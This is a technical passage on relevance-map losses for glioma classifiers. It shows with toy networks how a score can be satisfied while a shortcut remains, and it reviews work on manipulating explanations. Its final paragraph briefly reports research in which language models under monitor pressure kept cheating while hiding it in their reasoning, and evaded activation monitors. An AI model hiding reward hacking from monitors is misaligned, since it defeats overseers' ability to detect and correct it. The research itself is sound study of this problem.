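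General regularisation can explain gains in accuracy that come without better heatmaps. HINT and SCR improved accuracy this way when trained with random regions. AIM may also benefit partly from regularisation, because a network restricted to a quarter of its feature map can use fewer irrelevant details. LRPLoss could have a similar effect, in which case training with mirrored masks would give some of the same benefit.

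The opposite pattern, a better heatmap with no gain in accuracy, is common when the test images resemble the training images. Dropping a shortcut doesn't raise accuracy on such images, because the shortcut still works on them. Rao and colleagues raised the heatmap share by up to 23 points with boxes on just 25 photographs, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. LRPLoss's strongest setting produced much the same pattern on BraTS. The network may have dropped a shortcut that still worked there, or its heatmap may have changed while its decisions did not.

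## How a network can satisfy the score without using the tumour

A made-up network with two inputs can get a perfect tumour relevance score even though its tumour input decides nothing. The first input, $t$, is a tumour feature that equals 1 in every scan. The second, $b$, is a background cue, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, that equals 1 in HGG scans and 0 in LGG scans. The network computes

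$$z_{HGG} = t, \qquad z_{LGG} = 2t - 3b$$

In an HGG scan the outputs are 1 and −1, so the answer is HGG. In an LGG scan they are 1 and 2, so the answer is LGG. The network grades every scan correctly.

LRPLoss starts its map from the output of the true grade and, as Šefčík and Benešová describe it, counts only positive relevance. In an HGG scan, the HGG output contains only $t$, so all the relevance falls on the tumour. In an LGG scan, the LGG output also contains $b$, but $b$ is zero and receives no relevance. $S$ is therefore 1 for every scan, and LRPLoss equals plain cross-entropy. The network can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero by multiplying both outputs by a large enough number.

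Yet $t$ is the same in every scan, so the network can't use it to tell the grades apart. Removing the mark from an HGG scan changes the outputs to 1 and 2, and adding it to an LGG scan changes them to 1 and −1. Either change reverses the answer, and $S$ stays at 1 even when all the answers are wrong.

### The other class and negative evidence

The trick works because the mark lowers the LGG output, and LRPLoss never computes a map of the LGG output for an HGG scan. This is why Bassi and colleagues built ISNet to map every class.

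The table shows three possible maps of the same HGG scan. The last two columns give the tumour's share of the relevance, first counting only positive values and then using absolute values.

| Map starts from | Relevance of $t$ | Relevance of $b$ | Share, positive only | Share, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGG output | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LGG output | 2 | −3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| HGG minus LGG | −1 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

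Adding a map of the LGG output would not help LRPLoss by itself, because the loss would discard the −3. The loss would also have to count negative relevance, as ISNet does.

The second map requires little extra computation with two classes, but keeping negative relevance adds noise, which ISNet reduces with LRP-epsilon. Bassi and colleagues show that, in a ReLU network, LRP-epsilon multiplies the signal passing back through a neuron with value $a$ by $a/(a+\varepsilon)$. With their $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a neuron with value 1 passes back 99% of the signal and a neuron with value 0.01 passes back half.

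The mark shows most clearly in a map of the difference between the outputs, which Selective ISNet uses when there are two classes. The quantity this map starts from grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so Bassi and colleagues had to cap it in one of their programs. A glioma program could avoid the problem by subtracting one output from the other directly.

### Cancellation in a shared map

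Starting one map from both outputs at once looks like another way to save time, but it can hide the cue completely. Suppose the network uses half of the mark's effect to raise the HGG output and half to lower the LGG output:

$$z_{HGG} = t + 1.5b, \qquad z_{LGG} = 2t - 1.5b$$

The difference between the outputs is unchanged, so every probability is too. In a shared map of an HGG scan, the mark receives 1.5 from one output and −1.5 from the other, which add up to zero, while the tumour receives 3, so the map looks perfect.

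The z-plus map in Dual ISNet guards against this, and here it would show 1.5 for the mark. Once the penalty has removed the positive contribution, only the negative one remains in the first map, and the penalty can then act on it too. Dual ISNet requires a second map for every image and much more programming. Bassi and colleagues wrote a compact LRP program that works on any ReLU network, but it doesn't produce z-plus maps. Dual ISNet therefore needs their older program, which is about ten times as long and requires separate code for each type of network.

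Stochastic ISNet avoids cancellation by mapping one randomly chosen class per image. With two classes, each is mapped about half the time, so a cue that appears in only one class's map goes unpenalised in about half of the training steps.

### Shrinking and inflating relevance

A network can lower RRR's penalty by shrinking all its gradients. Bassi and colleagues saw this happen on images of 120 dog breeds with planted numbers. RRR's AUC was 0.941 with the numbers in place, 0.569 without them and 0.465 with them switched. An ordinary network's AUC fell only slightly more.

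The tumour relevance score is a ratio, so shrinking all relevance equally doesn't raise it, but inflating the tumour's relevance does. Suppose a background cue contributes 3 to the output for the true grade and a tumour feature $t = 1$ contributes 1, for a score of 0.25. If the network adds $96t$ to the outputs for both grades, the tumour's contribution rises to 97 and the score to 0.97. Softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs, so the predicted probabilities don't change.

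Mapping both classes doesn't expose this, because both maps contain the extra tumour relevance. A map of the difference does, because the extra amounts cancel. ISNet relies on its limits on total foreground relevance. To set them, the Faster ISNet procedure first trains an ordinary network for about four passes through the data, then measures the mean $M$ and standard deviation $D$ of its total absolute relevance during one more. The limits are

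$$C_1 = \max(M/5,\; M-3D), \qquad C_2 = \min(25\,C_1,\; M+3D)$$

This extra training run is a drawback because it has to be repeated for each new type of network or map. The limits also allow some inflation, since $C_2$ can be up to 25 times $C_1$, whereas LRPLoss has no such limit.

### Relevance that never reaches the pixels

LRP loses some relevance on the way back to the image, and this opens a gap that mapping every class does not close. Suppose an early neuron $f$ equals 1 when the scanner mark is present and 0 when it is absent, and a later neuron detects its absence:

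$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2f), \qquad z_{HGG} = 2t, \qquad z_{LGG} = t + 2v$$

The outputs are 2 and 1 for an HGG scan and 2 and 3 for an LGG scan, so the network again grades every scan correctly by using the mark. In HGG scans, $v$ is zero and carries no relevance. In LGG scans, $v$ receives 2 units of relevance, but its input $f$ is zero, so the constant 1 (the neuron's bias) absorbs them all. Neither class's map shows any relevance on the background, so ISNet's background penalty would be zero.

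LRP-epsilon gives the network a second way to lose relevance. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the neuron's value was 1, it is now 0.0001, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the neuron passes back only about 1% of the relevance it receives. Weight decay would discourage this by penalising the large outgoing weights.

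Both constructions are hypothetical, and ISNet's steady scores in the planted-shape tests suggest that its training did not produce either one there. A program could check for both by comparing the sum of the pixel relevances with the output. In the network that detects the mark's absence, the LGG output for an LGG scan is 3, but the pixel relevances sum to only 1.

### Maps that barely depend on the decision

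So far the maps have described the made-up networks correctly, apart from the relevance they lost, but some LRP rules have a deeper problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that maps made with the z-plus rule depend very little on a network's later layers, even though those layers produce the answer.

The z-plus rule passes relevance back through each layer in non-negative shares. Over many layers this works like repeated averaging. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the result approaches a single pattern regardless of how the relevance was distributed at the start. The last layer can then scale the whole map but can't move relevance within it.

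They measured how quickly this happens by putting pairs of random relevance values into the last layer, running each rule backwards and comparing the two resulting patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns are identical apart from their strength. The median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999 in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the same number of each as in Šefčík and Benešová's glioma network. In larger networks, z-plus maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were almost identical.

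Keeping some negative relevance does not always prevent this. A common rule that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones had the same problem. LRP-0 did not, and LRP-epsilon should behave similarly because it differs only by a small added constant. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial, which is another reason to count it in LRPLoss.

If LRPLoss used z-plus, a network could raise its score by making its early layers respond strongly to the tumour, while its last layers based the grade on something else. Šefčík and Benešová don't name their rule, so it is unclear how much this affects their results. Graz+, the Alzheimer's method, does use z-plus, but its networks also became more accurate, which a change to the maps alone would not explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem may matter less for Alzheimer's disease, because simple local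 features predict it and the scans lack conflicting evidence. This reasoning is weaker for gliomas, where the last layers may have to weigh signs of both grades within one tumour. Anyone using a relevance loss can test for the problem by making a map for each grade and checking whether the maps differ.

Grad-CAM doesn't have this convergence problem, but it can highlight places that don't affect the network's output. It gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all its cells. If a feature map has two cells with values 2 and 4, and the output equals the first value, the gradients are 1 and 0. The weight is then 0.5 and the heatmap values are 1 and 2, so the cell that doesn't affect the output is brighter. This can happen in networks with fully connected layers after the convolutions, because those layers can treat each position differently.

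Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau demonstrated the effect in a trained network that could not use the lower part of its input images. Several methods of the Grad-CAM family still highlighted that part. Sixt and colleagues also cite work by Viering and others, who could change Grad-CAM's heatmaps at will by only slightly altering a network's architecture.

### Networks built to mislead

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately trained networks to produce false maps. They took classifiers already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on the usual classification loss plus a weighted heatmap penalty. In one version, the penalty compared each heatmap with a fixed mask marking an uninformative region, such as the border of the image.

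A heatmap counted as fooled if it came close enough to the mask. The test set was 10,000 photographs not used in training. The LRP maps were taken at a late layer, though the manipulation also changed the pixel-level maps. Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | LRP maps fooled | Grad-CAM maps fooled | Original accuracy | Accuracy after fooling LRP | Accuracy after fooling Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
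| VGG19 | 87.5% | 89.2% | 72.4 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| ResNet50 | 83.2% | 97.3% | 76.1 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 26.6% | 81.8% | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.7 |

DenseNet121 resisted the LRP manipulation much better than the other two networks. Heo and colleagues suspect this is linked to the network's complexity but don't establish that it is.

Heo and colleagues tested whether changing a network's maps had also changed how it made decisions. They used a DenseNet121 that they had trained to suppress the pixels Grad-CAM originally ranked highest. When they disturbed pixels in the order of the original heatmap, the original and manipulated networks responded almost identically. The pixels highlighted by the new heatmap mattered less than randomly chosen ones. The manipulated network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image. This test covered only one combination of network and penalty,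 and it used Grad-CAM, so the evidence for LRP is less direct.

A second heatmap method sometimes reveals the manipulation. Training VGG19 to fool Grad-CAM fooled only 5.8% of its LRP maps. But training ResNet50 to fool LRP also fooled 42.1% of its Grad-CAM maps, so agreement between two methods is not strong evidence that either is right.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. In its simplest example, a bank decides on loans by giving the applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since (0.4 × income − tax) is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to its formula without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and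 an explanation based on them makes gender look irrelevant.

Images offer far more room for this. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and training fixes a network's outputs only for the combinations of pixel values that occur. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data vary in $d$ independent directions among $D$ input values, then for any chosen target map, another classifier gives exactly the same outputs on all the data and has a relevance map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target (after suitable rescaling). The theorem covers input gradients, gradient times input and LRP-epsilon. A three-channel BraTS slice has 172,800 input values, so if glioma slices varied in 1,000 independent directions, the error would be at most 0.006.

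The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and a real network might not be able to represent it. Anders and colleagues therefore trained networks on three sets of small images to produce maps shaped like the number 42. This worked for every method they tried, including LRP with the z-plus rule in all layers but the first. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

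Their proposed defence removes the part of each map that the data leave undetermined. The corrected maps were much harder to manipulate, but the correction requires estimating the directions in which real images vary. For one set of small photographs, this estimation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. A relevance loss would need to repeat it at every training step, which looks impractical.

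### What ordinary training tends to find

Training a glioma network with a relevance loss is uncomfortably close to the procedure Heo and colleagues used to produce deceptive heatmaps, although the intent is different. Both add a heatmap penalty to a classification loss, and both can use a mask as the target. Heo and colleagues could target the border of a photograph, which holds little useful evidence, so a network that actually relied on it would lose accuracy. A tumour does hold good evidence of its grade, and a network can lower the relevance loss by using that evidence. The two procedures are most alike when someone uses a relevance loss to further train a finished network that already relies on a shortcut.

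Ordinary gradient descent can also move a network towards the one described at the start of this section. Suppose a network begins with $z_{HGG} = t + b$ and $z_{LGG} = t$, so that it visibly uses the scanner mark, and $S$ is 0.5 for an HGG scan. The table shows how one training step on that scan changes the two weights of $b$ when the learning rate is 1 and the gradient passes through LRP.

| Loss | Change in HGG output's weight | Change in LGG output's weight |
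|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| LRPLoss, $k$ = 1 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| LRPLoss, $k$ = 3 | −1.61 | −2.15 |

Plain cross-entropy strengthens the mark's effect equally in both outputs. At $k = 3$, LRPLoss removes the mark's effect from the HGG output, where it would appear in the map, and strengthens it as negative evidence in the LGG output, which the map does not show. The gap between the outputs grows by 0.54 times the learning rate, so the network becomes more dependent on the mark while its score improves.

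A deep network might behave better. Its outputs share the early layers, so a penalty on the HGG map could weaken the neurons that detect the mark and reduce the mark's influence on both outputs. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger, and none of the LRPLoss experiments tested this.

In experiments with other methods, networks learned some of these loopholes through ordinary training. GAIN learned spurious mapping even though it was not explicitly trained to keep the shortcut, while ISNet, which closes more of the loopholes, was resistant to the planted shapes.

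The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Here the regularity would be that networks with higher tumour relevance scores depend more on the tumour. Even if this holds for networks trained in the usual way, it may not hold for networks trained on the score, because that training favours any change that raises the score, including changes that don't affect the network's decision. Such training may still succeed, but we can no longer infer from the score how much the network depends on the tumour, so we have to measure that again by other means.

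Language models have shown a similar pattern. In 2025, researchers penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Mild pressure could reduce the cheating, but under strong pressure models kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. Research in 2026 found that models also evaded monitors that read their internal activity, though under some training settings they stopped cheating.
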